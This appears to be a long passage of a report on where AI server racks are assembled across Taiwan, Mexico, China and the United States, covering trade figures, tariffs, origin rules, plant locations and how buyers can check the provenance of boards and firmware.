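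Later accounts have treated Alba's estimate as a measurement. *Implications of Increasing Mexican Exports of AI Data Servers* first presents 3 to 7 percent as an aspiration, then in its conclusion as the share Mexico already supplies. According to the post, this share is mainly direct labour, factory overheads and local transport.

Other evidence also suggests a low figure. The Swiss bank UBS estimated that Mexican makers of computers and other electronics import more than 95 percent of their inputs, according to Mexico News Daily. That estimate covers far more than AI servers, and it counts only inputs, whereas the value of the finished product also includes wages and profit. The Atlantic Council article describes a visit to a company making AI servers in Mexico, whose executives said they had more than 2,000 suppliers. None were Mexican, apart from those providing packaging, transport and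 services.

A factory that contributes only 3 percent of a rack's value may have had access to all of its servers. Loading firmware onto every management controller in the rack, for example, adds almost nothing to its value. Tom's Hardware put the top price of a Vera Rubin rack at $8.8 million, and 3 to 7 percent of that is roughly $260,000 to $620,000. The chips account for most of the rest.

### Counting the same servers twice

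Mexico's imports help show how the work divides between Taiwan and Mexico. In the first half of 2026, Mexico bought $28.4 billion of servers from Taiwan, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Picture This* (2026). That was nearly twice as much as in all of 2025, and 47 percent of the $60.4 billion of servers that Mexico sold to the United States. The most likely reason Mexico imports so many servers while also exporting them is that its factories put them into racks, as Pegatron planned to do.

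In those six months, Taiwan sold $28.4 billion of servers to Mexico and $72.2 billion to the United States, and Mexico sold $60.4 billion to the United States. These sales total $161 billion, but only $132.6 billion of goods reached the United States. If every server Taiwan sold to Mexico went on to the United States inside a rack during the same six months, the total counts the $28.4 billion twice, once as trays leaving Taiwan and again as part of the racks leaving Mexico.

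US import figures avoid this error because each tray crosses the US border only once. The error occurs when someone adds up several countries' exports to estimate how many servers the world makes, or adds Mexico's exports to Taiwan's to measure what each contributes. If the supposition is right, Mexican plants and suppliers outside Taiwan's server factories accounted for at most $32 billion of Mexico's sales. Much of that would be imported switches, power equipment and chips.

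The comparison cannot prove that 47 percent of Mexico's exports were Taiwanese servers. Some of the imports may have stayed in Mexico, gone to Canada or still been in a factory at the end of June, which matters when trade is growing this quickly. Some may have been ordinary servers. Companies that ship between their own plants also have some freedom in setting the price they declare. The figure also understates Taiwan's whole contribution because it excludes boards and chips that arrive separately under other codes. Mexico's imports of all goods from Taiwan came to $43.9 billion in the same period, according to the Bank of Mexico data in Mexico News Daily.

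The Taiwanese share also depends on which export figure is used as the denominator. S&P Global Market Intelligence puts Mexico's server exports to all countries at $82.9 billion for the half-year, which would reduce the share to 34 percent. The United States took about 94 percent of Mexico's server exports over the previous twelve months, which suggests half-year sales to the US of around $78 billion, well above the $60.4 billion that Banamex reported.

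Origin rules could explain part of this gap. US import statistics classify goods by country of origin, so a rack like Pegatron's can leave Mexico as a Mexican export and then enter US figures as an import from Taiwan. If this is common, plants in Mexico handle more of the racks bound for the United States than the import figures suggest. The two sources may also count different products, and the published totals aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

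### Shipping records, company filings and regional data

Shipping records can name the companies and ports involved, which customs statistics leave out. For example, Journal of Commerce's *Importers & Exporters Top 100 2026* (2026) uses PIERS, a commercial database of such records, to follow consumer electronics production to Vietnam. The method works less well for AI racks because public US records mainly cover sea freight, while racks cross the Mexican border by truck and valuable boards can travel by air. Sea records might still reveal chassis or cables bound for a Mexican plant through a US port. A container that lands at Los Angeles or Long Beach can reach Mexico in less than two days, according to *Implications of Increasing Mexican Exports of AI Data Servers*.

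Company filings are better for finding plants. Kelly used manufacturers' investment disclosures to identify where Taiwanese companies were building servers in Mexico and Texas, but warned that announced projects don't always reach their planned size or stay on schedule. National investment statistics are harder to use because Taiwanese companies sent $21.6 billion through holding companies in Caribbean financial centres in 2025, and it isn't possible to say how much of that ended up in the United States or Mexico. A filing that divides work by site, as Wiwynn's supply chain chart does, is much more useful than one that gives only a factory's address.

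Mexico also publishes trade figures by state. The economy ministry, Secretaría de Economía, has a public data page for each six-digit code, such as *Digital Storage Units for Automatic Processing Data*, which compares states' specialisation and shows trading partners. Chihuahua, the state that includes Ciudad Juárez, supplied almost two thirds of Mexico's exports under heading 8471 in 2024, according to Kelly. EMSNow's *Mexico’s soaring tech exports have taken the lead over the automotive sector* gives Chihuahua 46 percent of computer equipment exports and Jalisco, whose capital is Guadalajara, 23 percent. The sources may define the category differently, but both narrow the search to a few cities.

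State figures combined with a list of plants can suggest which company made most of a region's exports, but they are less reliable for identifying the stage of work done there. Kelly reports that Mexico's exports of server boards and other parts grew from roughly $2 billion in 2023 to $9.2 billion in 2025. Some of those boards may have been soldered in Mexico, but others could have come from Asia and passed through on their way to a plant in Texas.

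Customs rulings are an underused public source. The Pegatron letter lists the company, the rack model, the countries that supplied the parts and the work planned in Mexico, which is more detail than most press releases give. Manufacturers that want to sell to the US government can also request a formal decision on origin. Customs then publishes a notice with the decision attached, as it did for a product called the Neat Board Pro (U.S. Customs and Border Protection, 2025). However, a ruling relies on the importer's own description, and the company may later move the work.

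### What a buyer can establish about its own rack

A buyer can ask for a bill of materials, which lists every part in a product. A costed version also gives the value of each part. In one customs application, an importer gave U.S. Customs and Border Protection a list covering about 91,500 components, with quantities and values for each country. The components were worth $1.13 million. China supplied 35 percent of them by value, while Canada supplied 27 percent by value but 6 percent by number.

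A manufacturer that has prepared such a list for customs would find it hard to argue that it can't meet a customer's request. But the buyer should ask for more than the importer provided, because a list of countries doesn't identify the factory that soldered a board, and a part's value is a poor guide to how much damage it could do. A cheap chip that stores firmware deserves more attention than an expensive metal cold plate. The buyer needs to know the maker, the plant and any approved substitutes for each board, drive, network card and management controller.

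Serial numbers can link that general list to the delivered rack. The buyer can read them from each tray and board and ask the manufacturer where and when that unit went through board assembly, server assembly and rack integration. The answers should agree with the dates on test results, repair records and shipping documents. For a rack from Ciudad Juárez, the answers could show whether workers there built the trays or received them complete from Taiwan. A gap of several weeks between two tests, or a repair at a plant that isn't on the list, would justify further questions.

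Firmware needs a separate history because several plants may have rewritten it. A useful record gives the version, the time and place of each installation, and a cryptographic hash, a short value calculated from the code. If the code changes, so does the hash, so the buyer can compare it with one from the firmware's developer. A valid digital signature shows who approved the code but not which factory installed it. Neither check would reveal an unrecorded version that someone installed and later replaced.

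Managers acting for a government could falsify any of these records that come from the plant under suspicion. The buyer should therefore compare records from companies that don't depend on each other. Nvidia, for example, could say which plant it sent a batch of processors to, and the carrier could say where it collected the finished trays. If the manufacturer claims to have soldered a board in Texas but Nvidia's records show that it sent the board's processors to Taiwan, at least one record is wrong or there was an unexplained transfer.

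## How server assembly left China and what is still made there

China's share of US computer-equipment purchases fell from 60.4 percent in 2017 to 2 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Banamex figures in Mexico News Daily. Tariffs, export controls, fear of spying, customers' requests and rising wages all contributed to the fall, but at different times. Final assembly has moved furthest, while Chinese factories still make circuit boards, cables and other parts for racks assembled in other countries.

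### The build-up in China

Taiwanese manufacturers began investing in China in the 1990s and invested faster after the country joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. According to Kelly, this investment peaked in 2010 at more than $14.5 billion, about 85 percent of all Taiwanese investment abroad. China's share has fallen since 2012, to about a third by 2020 and below 10 percent in 2024 and 2025. Kelly attributes the decline partly to higher Chinese wages, a weaker economic outlook and geopolitical risk. The decline began six years before the first US tariffs, so they can't have started it.

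Companies that invested less in new Chinese factories kept running their old ones. DIGITIMES Research estimated that 90 percent of motherboards came from China in 2017, according to CRN's *Supermicro To Move Production Out Of China Over Customer Concerns*.

Final assembly was less concentrated. Acer opened a plant in Ciudad Juárez in 1998, and Foxconn, Wistron and others followed it to Mexico to build personal computers for American brands. By 2015 the United States was importing about $25 billion of computers and parts a year from Mexico and almost none from Taiwan, according to the Federal Reserve's *Mexico in U.S. Supply Chains*. *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that Mexico supplied roughly 70 percent of US server imports between 2019 and 2022.

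Many of those Mexican machines probably contained Chinese boards. But the 60.4 percent figure covers computer equipment in general, including laptops, so it probably overstates how much final assembly of servers for American customers took place in China.

### The tariffs of 2018 and the return to Taiwan

The United States began putting tariffs on a wide range of Chinese goods in 2018. China's share of motherboard production fell from 90 to 50 percent that year, according to the same DIGITIMES Research estimate. Wages rarely change fast enough to explain such a drop.

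Fear of spying is another possible cause. In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek alleged that Chinese spies had added a malicious chip to Supermicro's servers, but Supermicro and the customers named in the story denied it. In 2019, Nikkei Asian Review reported that Supermicro was telling suppliers to move production out of China. Its sources, including an unnamed Supermicro executive, said American customers had asked not to receive Chinese-made motherboards.

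People at two companies that worked with Supermicro gave CRN a different account. One, at a distributor, said the story had initially worried customers but none had cancelled orders, and he hadn't heard of any asking Supermicro to leave China for security reasons. The other, an executive at a system builder, hadn't heard any security concerns at all. Both thought the tariffs might have contributed to the decision. Both also had a commercial reason to play down the allegations, and Supermicro's government-related customers may have made requests they didn't know about.

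The timing also suggests that tariffs were the main cause of the 2018 fall. The Bloomberg story appeared in October, and the distributor said that customers take three to six months or longer to validate a new server platform, so the story could hardly have moved many production lines by December. Manufacturers had known about the tariffs for longer, because Washington began publishing lists of targeted goods in April.

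From 2019, Taiwan's government also encouraged manufacturers to return from China by offering them subsidised loans, help finding land and permission to hire more foreign workers. Kelly attributes their return to both government incentives and tensions between the United States and China.

The best evidence on the effect of the tariffs comes from Mexico. Its average annual exports to the United States were about $125 billion higher in 2021–24 than in 2014–17. Federal Reserve economists attributed 53 percent of the increase to trade diversion, meaning purchases that American tariffs on China had redirected to Mexico, 35 percent to growth that was already under way, and 12 percent to other factors. By the end of 2024, Mexico's exports of the kinds of goods that faced tariffs when they came from China were about 50 percent above their mid-2018 level, while its exports of other goods had risen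 by about 20 percent.

The economists attribute 1 of the 53 percentage points of diversion to Chinese goods that merely passed through Mexico, and 14 to production by Chinese companies there. The other 38 should include production by Taiwanese manufacturers. The estimate covers all of Mexico's exports, so the effect on servers alone could be larger or smaller.

Utar, Cebreros Zurita and Torres (2025), in *The US-China Trade War and the Relocation of Global Value Chains*, used confidential records of individual Mexican companies from 2015 to 2021 and measured each company's exposure to the tariffs by what it had traded beforehand. They found that the tariffs raised Mexican companies' exports to the United States and their imports from Asia. This fits an industry that moved final assembly but kept many of its suppliers. A separate Dallas Fed article calls the tariffs the "principal catalyst"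 for the wider shift in trade.

### The AI boom and customers' requests

US imports of computers and parts from Mexico, adjusted for inflation, rose from about $50 billion a year at the end of 2022 to about $125 billion in 2025, according to the Federal Reserve. Imports from Taiwan grew faster, from about $50 billion in 2023 to $180 billion in 2025. AI servers probably accounted for most of this growth.

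American export controls kept much of this work out of China. In October 2022 the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China, including Nvidia's best GPUs. A tariff makes Chinese assembly more expensive, but a plant can't assemble the servers at all without the processors. Nvidia introduced its 72-GPU racks after the controls began, so assembly of these racks mostly started outside China.

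Mexico News Daily's *US tech giants want AI-related hardware manufactured in Mexico* summarises a 2024 Wall Street Journal report that some of the largest American AI companies had asked their Taiwanese manufacturers to build more in Mexico. The companies wanted to avoid having much of their production end up in China, as had happened with smartphones. Foxconn was reportedly already making AI servers in Mexico for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise had asked suppliers to move some server production to Mexico and Southeast Asia.

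Mexico had drawbacks. Managers there told the Journal that they hired private security to stop gangs from stealing chips, and that Mexican workers were less willing than Chinese workers to do overtime. Water and electricity shortages were also risks. But Inventec's manager in Mexico said that one leading American AI company had inspected the plants and chosen Mexico over the United States.

These requests partly overlap with the other causes, because a customer may ask for a server made in Mexico to avoid a tariff. In November 2024, shortly after Donald Trump won a second term, TrendForce relayed a report that Microsoft had told suppliers to stockpile server components before he could raise tariffs. Microsoft also urged them to make components outside China. It had started moving a large part of its server production out of the country that year, according to Gizmodo's *Microsoft Joins Big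 Tech Giants Looking to Exit China Operations*.

### How China's share fell to 2 percent

In April 2025 the US administration exempted computers, including servers, from its new country-by-country tariffs. Other duties on Chinese goods still applied, which left Taiwan and Mexico with a cost advantage over China. Manufacturers in Mexico and Canada also made more use of USMCA. The share of the two countries' exports to the United States that met its terms rose from less than half to almost 80 percent in 2025, according to Brookings' *USMCA has strengthened economic integration in North America*.

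China's share fell partly because the market grew. If a country has 60 percent of a market and its sales stay the same while the market triples, its share drops to 20 percent. That is still well above 2 percent, so China's sales probably fell too. At the totals implied by Banamex's figures, 2 percent is between $3.5 billion and $4 billion over six months.

If Washington dropped its tariffs, assembly of ordinary servers could return to Chinese factories that still have the workers and suppliers. Assembling racks with the best American chips there would also require looser export controls, and some customers might still refuse racks made in China.

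### The chip tariff and its data centre exemption

In January 2026, President Trump imposed a narrow 25 percent tariff on semiconductor products under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets a president restrict imports on national security grounds. The Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) lists three customs codes, including 8471.50, but the tariff covers only products with a chip whose computing performance and memory bandwidth fall within one of two ranges. The main targets are Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, according to a White House fact sheet cited by Supply Chain Dive.

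The tariff does not appear to cover GB200 and GB300 racks, whatever their destination. Its higher range ends at a memory bandwidth of 6,200 gigabytes per second, and the Nvidia Blackwell GPUs in these racks reach about 8,000.

Products that do fall within the ranges are exempt if they are for a US data centre, which the proclamation defines as a facility needing more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. About 830 GB200 racks, at 120 kilowatts each, would use that much, excluding the building's cooling. Smaller sites may qualify under other exemptions, such as those for research, start-ups and the public sector. Importers pay the 25 percent on top of any rate USMCA sets, so meeting the agreement's rules doesn't avoid it.

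The exemption matters more as a precedent for later tariffs. The proclamation describes a second phase with broader tariffs at a "significant" rate and relief for companies that invest in American chip production. The Commerce Department was due to report on data centre chips by 1 July 2026 so that the president could decide whether to change the tariff. It had published nothing by 27 August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026).

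In October, CCIA said the exemption was still under review. It cited reports that the administration was preparing a second phase that would cover servers, possibly without the exemption. CCIA, which opposes the idea, estimated that a 25 percent tariff on chips and servers would act like a 15.6 percent tax on building data centres.

In a brief funded by CCIA, CSIS considered a tariff on products that contain chips but not on the chips themselves. Such a tariff would probably bring more server assembly to the United States, but the new capacity would take several years to build.

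### The November 2026 proposal

A separate set of tariffs could affect the parts of a rack more than the rack itself. The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR, 2026) proposed them on 25 November 2026 under Section 301, which allows tariffs in response to unfair trade practices. They would apply to goods from 14 economies that USTR accuses of supporting too much manufacturing capacity. The proposed rates go up to 20 percent for most Chinese goods and 15 percent for Taiwanese ones, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026). The tariffs are not in effect yet, and requests to speak at the hearings are due by 5 January 2027.

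The draft tariff on Taiwan exempts almost everything expensive. *301草案細節曝光 AI伺服器擬豁免* (羅, 2026) reports that the exemptions cover servers, processing units, storage units, circuit board assemblies, network switches and chips. Power supplies, fans, heat exchangers and batteries are exempt only if they are for civil aircraft. A complete rack from Taiwan would therefore be exempt, but a power supply shipped separately to a plant in Texas would not. The duty could be 15 percent, or up to 25 percent under an alternative version of the plan.

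Accounts of the tariff rate on Chinese goods seem to conflict. China Money Network's *U.S. Proposes New Tariffs on China and 13 Other Trade Partners* (2026) reports that total duties on some products could exceed 40 percent, while Newsroom America reports that USTR took existing Section 301 duties into account. Most likely, the 20 percent limit applies to duties from Trump's second term, and older duties are added to those. Econbrowser's *What the Heck Is “Structural Excess Capacity”?* (2026) quotes an August report that described the duties this way. The duty would be no more than 10 percent on some Chinese goods and zero on others, so the rate for a server part depends on which list it is on.

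None of this gives manufacturers much reason to remove Chinese parts from a rack they assemble abroad. A Chinese power supply sent to Texas would enter the United States as a Chinese product. The same power supply, installed in a rack in Taiwan, would normally enter as part of a Taiwanese product, because customs gives the finished rack a single country of origin. The draft could even favour assembly in Taiwan over Texas, though power supplies and fans are a small part of a rack's cost.

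### American pressure on Mexico

New origin rules for Mexico could affect server assembly there in ways the tariffs don't. In July 2026, eNCA's *AI boom lifts Mexico tech exports, complicating Trump trade goals* (2026) reported that computer equipment had overtaken cars as Mexico's largest export to the United States. *USMCA shifts to annual review as trade deficit keeps pressure on Mexico* (Chuang, 2026) reports that the three USMCA countries moved to annual reviews of the agreement the same month, because Washington had declined to extend it for 16 years in its current form. Taiwanese manufacturers in Mexico are therefore less certain which rules will apply to their plants.

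In September the Wall Street Journal reported that American negotiators wanted Mexico to accept a limit on parts from outside North America in AI hardware, something like the 75 percent rule for cars. 观察者网's Chinese-language summary, *近100%AI设备运往美国，墨西哥被敲打* (2026), describes the proposal as early-stage, with no percentage or timetable for servers. Mexico had agreed to raise tariffs on Chinese goods and act against transshipment, but it opposed specific content requirements. According to Lee, Mexican officials had begun consulting Taiwanese server makers about a compromise.

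A rule requiring 75 percent North American content would be nearly impossible for an AI server to meet today. CSIS estimates that chips make up as much as 87 percent of a server's value in data centres designed for AI. Even if every other part came from North America, the server would fall short unless most of the chips counted as North American. A rule that excluded only Chinese parts would be much easier to meet, because the expensive chips mostly come from Taiwan and South Korea.

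American companies have objected to tighter rules of origin and would prefer investment incentives, financing and cooperation between customs agencies, according to Tapia's *Empresas de EU rechazan endurecer las reglas de origen* (2026). The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times suggested in *Will US sourcing rules shock AI hardware supply chain?* (2026) that Washington might be using the trade talks to reshape the region's AI supply chain.

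The White House's trade office also accuses China of sending goods through other countries to avoid tariffs, which China denies. The Federal Reserve's estimate gives little support to this claim for Mexico, at least up to 2024, and Brookings found no clear sign of transshipment through Mexico or Canada in 2025. Chinese parts in products assembled in Mexico are a separate issue, and customs officials find them much harder to spot.

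Mexico and the United States may settle some of this soon. Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, hoped to sign a deal with Trump at a summit on 14–15 December, according to *The Tariff Deal Sheinbaum Wants* (Barber, 2026). Mexico wants lower tariffs on cars, steel and aluminium, and a promise that it won't face new Section 301 duties. USTR has yet to decide its case against Mexico. Sheinbaum described the deal as separate from the USMCA talks (*¿Un acuerdo sin Canadá?*, El Financiero, 2026), so it may leave the question of Chinese parts open.

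### What Chinese factories still make

Factories in China still build servers for Chinese buyers. American import statistics don't count these machines, so China's 2 percent share doesn't show how many it makes. Kelly writes that Taiwanese companies have kept significant production in China. A manufacturer may therefore build racks in Texas for an American lab while depending on Chinese plants for other business, which could give Beijing some influence over it.

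Parts matter more directly to a foreign buyer. The clearest public list comes from an October 2025 Nikkei report about American companies' efforts to stop relying on China. According to TrendForce's summary, *Microsoft Reportedly Moving Most Laptop and Server Production Outside China*, these efforts had reached optical fibres, cables, connectors, printed circuit boards and passive parts (simple components such as resistors). China was probably still supplying these parts, because the companies would otherwise have had little reason to look for new sources.

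Power supplies, fans and cooling parts are harder to trace. Taiwanese companies that make them have long had factories in China, but public trade figures don't show how much of those factories' output ends up in AI racks. Mexico's imports of Chinese electronics grew from about $50 billion in 2017 to $60 billion in 2024, according to the Federal Reserve, but those figures cover far more than server parts.

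The origin of a circuit board is especially easy to miss. A Chinese factory may make the bare board, with its layers of copper wiring, and a Taiwanese plant may then solder on the chips. Customs may treat the finished board as Taiwanese, because soldering can determine origin. A buyer who asks only where the board was assembled won't learn where the bare board was made.

Some of these parts also carry firmware. The table describes typical designs, which vary between manufacturers.

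| Part | Firmware | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Bare circuit boards, connectors, passive parts | None | Boards carry data between chips, and reinstalling software can't fix an altered one |
| Copper cables | Usually none; some store identification data | They carry data between trays |
| Optical and other active cables | Often | They carry data, and their firmware can affect the connection |
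| Power supplies | Usually | They report to the rack's management system and can cut its power |
| Backup batteries | Usually | Their controllers govern charging and safety shutdowns |
| Fans | Sometimes, in a simple motor controller | A failure can make servers overheat or slow down |
| Cold plates and coolant pipes | None | A leak or blockage can stop the rack |
| Pumps and coolant distribution units | Usually | They often connect to a management network and may cool several racks |

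Most of the firmware in this table runs on equipment that never handles model weights. An attacker who controlled a power supply or a pump could more easily stop a rack than steal data from it. But if the device shares a network with the management controllers, the attacker might use it to reach more sensitive systems. A buyer can reduce that risk by keeping power and cooling equipment on a separate network.

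Firmware is also a poor way to rank the parts. A bare circuit board has none, yet almost all of a server's data passes through circuit boards. Management controllers, drives and network cards have far more powerful firmware than fans do. TrendForce's summary doesn't mention them, but it gives only examples, so some of them may come from China too.

### Requests to remove Chinese parts

Microsoft's requests go furthest. According to Nikkei's sources, it told suppliers that at least 80 percent of a server's bill of materials had to come from outside China. It also wanted them to make its new servers, including the components, entirely outside the country as early as 2026. Semafor's *Microsoft to move most of hardware manufacturing outside of China* (2025) gives a similar account but relies on Nikkei, so it isn't independent confirmation. The reports describe Microsoft's requests, which its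 suppliers may not have met.

The 80 percent rule could also be weaker than it sounds. TrendForce doesn't specify whether the share refers to cost or to the number of parts. If it refers to cost, an AI server with 87 percent of its value in Taiwanese and Korean chips would pass even if everything else came from China. Counting parts wouldn't be much better, since a resistor would count as much as a network card. A buyer worried about tampering would do better to ban specific Chinese parts, starting with circuit boards and anything that carries firmware.

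Amazon's cloud business was moving production of its servers, particularly those for AI, out of China, and Google was pressing suppliers to expand in Thailand. Amazon had also considered buying fewer circuit boards from SYE, a Chinese company that has supplied it for years. SYE already has factories outside China, so if security was the reason, Amazon may have been worried about who owned the supplier as well as where it made the boards.

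## Plants in Taiwan, Mexico and the United States

Most of the final assembly that left China now takes place in Taiwan and Mexico. Manufacturers have also been opening plants in the United States, mainly in Texas, and one of these makes GPU boards in volume. But Taiwan probably still makes most of the world's GPU boards, and some American and Mexican plants depend on boards or complete trays from Asia.

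### The main plants in December 2026

The table lists the most important plants for AI racks. It marks a production start as unconfirmed if the planned date has passed and it is unclear whether production began.

| Company | Location | Work | Known customer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron | Taiwan, several sites | All stages between them | Nvidia, cloud companies | Producing |
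| Wiwynn | Tainan, Taiwan | Board assembly | Cloud companies | Producing, expanding |
| Pegatron | Taiwan | Server assembly for racks finished in Mexico | Not public | Producing |
| Foxconn | Chihuahua state, Mexico | AI servers | Not public for this site | Producing, expanding |
| Foxconn | Guadalajara, Mexico | Nvidia GB200 products | Nvidia | Due early 2026, start unconfirmed |
| Wiwynn | Ciudad Juárez, Mexico | Server assembly, rack integration | Cloud companies | Producing, expanding |
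| Pegatron | Ciudad Juárez, Mexico | Servers, rack integration | Not public | Open; AI servers due from late 2025 |
| Inventec | Ciudad Juárez, Mexico | Servers | Not public | Producing |
| Quanta | Monterrey, Mexico | Server assembly | Not public | Producing |
| Wistron | Fort Worth, Texas | Board assembly | Nvidia | Producing since July 2026; second plant planned |
| Foxconn | Houston, Texas | Servers, probably some boards | Apple | Producing; expansion due early 2027 |
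| Foxconn | Houston, Texas | Containers of tested Vera Rubin equipment | Not public; Nvidia's design | Due early 2027 |
| Wiwynn | Socorro, Texas | Server assembly, rack integration | Amazon | Producing since late 2025, expanding |
| Pegatron | Georgetown, Texas | Nvidia servers | Not public | Due spring 2026, start unconfirmed |
| Quanta | Fremont, California | Server assembly, probably rack integration | Not public | Producing; expansion due 2028 |
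| Quanta | Nashville, Tennessee | Server assembly | Not public | Producing; power limits growth |
| Inventec | Texas | AI servers | Not public | Announced |
| Wistron | California | AI server development, testing and manufacturing | Not public | Conversion announced, start unconfirmed |

The entries for Taiwan are the least detailed. New plants leave a public record because companies hold opening ceremonies and negotiate tax incentives for them, but companies have less reason to describe a factory that has run for years. A buyer whose boards come from Taiwan will therefore usually have to ask the manufacturer in which town and building the boards were made.

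### Why GPU boards and new designs stay in Taiwan

In 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that Taiwan made more than 90 percent of the GPU modules and boards for Nvidia's AI servers. A senior Foxconn executive called Houston the company's "top priority" because production was so concentrated in Taiwan, according to Evertiq's summary of the investigation, *Trump's first onshoring win isn’t the iPhone*.

Rack integration has moved more readily than board assembly partly because racks are heavy. A finished rack weighs about 1,800 kilograms and contains up to two miles of copper cable, so it is expensive to ship across an ocean. A GPU board is light and valuable, so a manufacturer can fly it from Taiwan to a plant near the customer for a small fraction of its value.

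Taiwan also has the engineers who design the boards. The first boards of a new design often have faults, and these engineers can correct them faster if the production line is nearby. Wiwynn's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes the company's plants in Tainan and Malaysia as providing both research and development and manufacturing, while it describes the Texas plant mainly as a way to make supply in North America more reliable. Wistron was still adding engineering capacity in Taiwan when it planned its Texas plant. Its chief executive gave an update on Texas at the groundbreaking for a new research centre in Taipei, according to Taiwan News.

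The order in which designs reached Texas fits this explanation. When Wistron opened its Fort Worth plant in July 2026, the plant was making boards for the older GB300 and had not yet started its Vera Rubin line. Quanta had told reporters in January that it expected to ship its first Rubin servers in August (Taipei Times, 2026). The Fort Worth plant therefore began with a design that manufacturers already knew how to make, weeks before the next one was due to ship.

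This advantage could shrink. Wistron simulated the whole Fort Worth factory on computers before construction and used the simulation to train workers, so it may be able to copy a production line abroad faster than before. Nvidia says its main chip manufacturer, TSMC, is already producing Blackwell chips in Phoenix, Arizona. This gives board plants an American source for at least part of the most valuable component. Space in Taiwan is also in demand. In October 2026 the display maker AUO sold part of its Taichung plant to TSMC for $1.2 billion and ended a planned deal with Quanta, DIGITIMES reported.

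There doesn't seem to be a newer estimate of Taiwan's share, but output at Fort Worth gives some idea of how far it could have fallen. KGI forecasts 65,000 to 70,000 Nvidia racks in 2026, which implies 2.3 to 2.5 million boards, with 72 GPUs in each rack and two on each board. Nvidia says Fort Worth is increasing production to "tens of thousands" of boards a month. If the plant made 20,000 a month from August to December, it would supply 100,000 boards, about 4 percent of the year's total.

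Taiwan's share for all of 2026 was therefore probably still at least 85 percent, unless Foxconn's plants in Houston and Guadalajara made many more boards than the company has disclosed. The share could fall faster in 2027. At 20,000 to 50,000 boards a month, output from Fort Worth alone would equal roughly 10 to 25 percent of average monthly demand in 2026.

### Ciudad Juárez, Guadalajara and Monterrey

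Quintana (2026) writes in *Dónde ‘se fabrica’ la inteligencia artificial*, a column in the newspaper El Financiero, that Mexico's part in AI hardware began mainly in Ciudad Juárez and Guadalajara. Taiwanese manufacturers took up 4.7 million square feet of industrial space in Ciudad Juárez between 2023 and 2025, according to data in Kelly's article, second only to American companies, which took up 6 million. In Guadalajara, Taiwanese manufacturers took up more new space than companies from any other country.

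Foxconn has the largest operations in Mexico of any Taiwanese server maker. In 2024 it disclosed a $241 million investment to expand its plants in Chihuahua so that they could make AI servers. Inventec, Pegatron and Wiwynn have opened or expanded server plants in Ciudad Juárez within about three years, and each announced investments of $75 million to $250 million.

Taiwan News reported that Pegatron planned to start mass-producing AI servers in Mexico in the third quarter of 2025, on a fully automated line meant to ease a shortage of workers. The GB300 rack in Pegatron's customs application was to use trays assembled in Taiwan, but the company may assemble other servers in Mexico from separate parts, so its racks from Mexico may not all follow the same route.

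Wiwynn aims to double its combined capacity in Mexico and the United States by 2027 (Lee, 2026, *Wiwynn expands US, Mexico plants, aiming to double capacity by 2027*). It used to lease its North American factories but is now buying land to build its own. This suggests it expects to stay, because a leased factory is easier to leave than one it owns.

In October 2024 Foxconn announced a plant in Guadalajara that would be the world's largest for Nvidia's GB200 "superchip". Kelly wrote that it was due to open in early 2026, but it isn't clear whether it did. Tu (2026), in *Foxconn scales AI server production in US and Mexico*, reported in August that the company was increasing its output in Mexico, but Foxconn also has plants in Chihuahua, so the increase doesn't prove that the Guadalajara plant had started production.

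Foxconn's plans for Guadalajara are also unclear. Nvidia uses "superchip" for a board that combines its GPUs with a CPU, so Foxconn's announcement could mean that the plant would assemble boards. But people also use the name loosely for servers that contain the board. The difference matters to a buyer worried about tampering, because board assembly gives the deepest access. The GB200 is two product versions behind Vera Rubin, so Foxconn has probably changed its plans for the production line.

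Quanta chose Monterrey, in the north-east, where it disclosed large investments in AI servers and parts for electric vehicles. In January 2026 a Quanta executive said the company's "server node" factory in Mexico had started volume production that quarter. He didn't name the city, but it is probably the Monterrey plant. A node is one of the servers in a rack, so the factory apparently assembles servers rather than integrating them into racks. The nodes could then go into racks at a Quanta plant in the United States.

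### What the American plants do

Wistron's plant in **Fort Worth**, known as D1, assembles boards. Wu and Wu (2026) report in *Wistron opens first U.S. smart manufacturing facility* that Wistron bought the site in April 2025 and began mass production in July 2026. About 60 percent of the work is automated. NVIDIA's *Built in Fort Worth* gives the plant's size as 324,000 square feet. The plant had created more than 500 jobs by its opening, and a total of 1,000 was planned by the end of 2026.

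Wistron's Fort Worth plant makes boards that still have to go into trays and racks, possibly in another country. Converge Digest's *Wistron Opens $700M Texas Plant to Build NVIDIA GB300 and Vera Rubin* lists the work as "AI system assembly" but measures the output in boards per month. Wistron's announcement, *Wistron Celebrates Grand Opening of First U.S. Smart Factory* (2026), also presents the superchip as the plant's product. Some descriptions suggest that the plant ships complete AI computers. At the opening, Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that Wistron was "cranking them out in volume", but the machine he described, which weighs two tons, has one and a half million parts and is priced at $4 million, is a whole rack.

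A buyer should also ask how much of the board assembly takes place in Fort Worth. "Mass production" could mean that the plant solders every chip onto a bare board, or that it finishes and tests boards that arrive partly assembled. Wistron's large investment makes full assembly more likely.

**Houston.** Foxconn's best-documented work in Houston is for Apple. A Foxconn affiliate bought buildings there for $142 million in 2025 and leased them to Q-Edge, another Foxconn company, according to The Real Deal's *Foxconn to pour $72M into Apple AI server manufacturing facility in Houston* (2026). Q-Edge makes AI servers for Apple's data centres and plans to make motherboards too. A $71.9 million expansion is due to be finished in early 2027.

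Q-Edge's application to a US government board gives more detail about the production stages. The company wanted to manufacture in a foreign-trade zone, where companies can process imported parts before paying duty on them, so it had to list what it might make and import. The Federal Register's *Foreign-Trade Zone (FTZ) 84, Notification of Proposed Production Activity* (2025) summarises the list. The products include servers and server motherboards with processors. The imports include solder paste, bare circuit boards, resistors, processors and memory chips, which a plant would need for board assembly.

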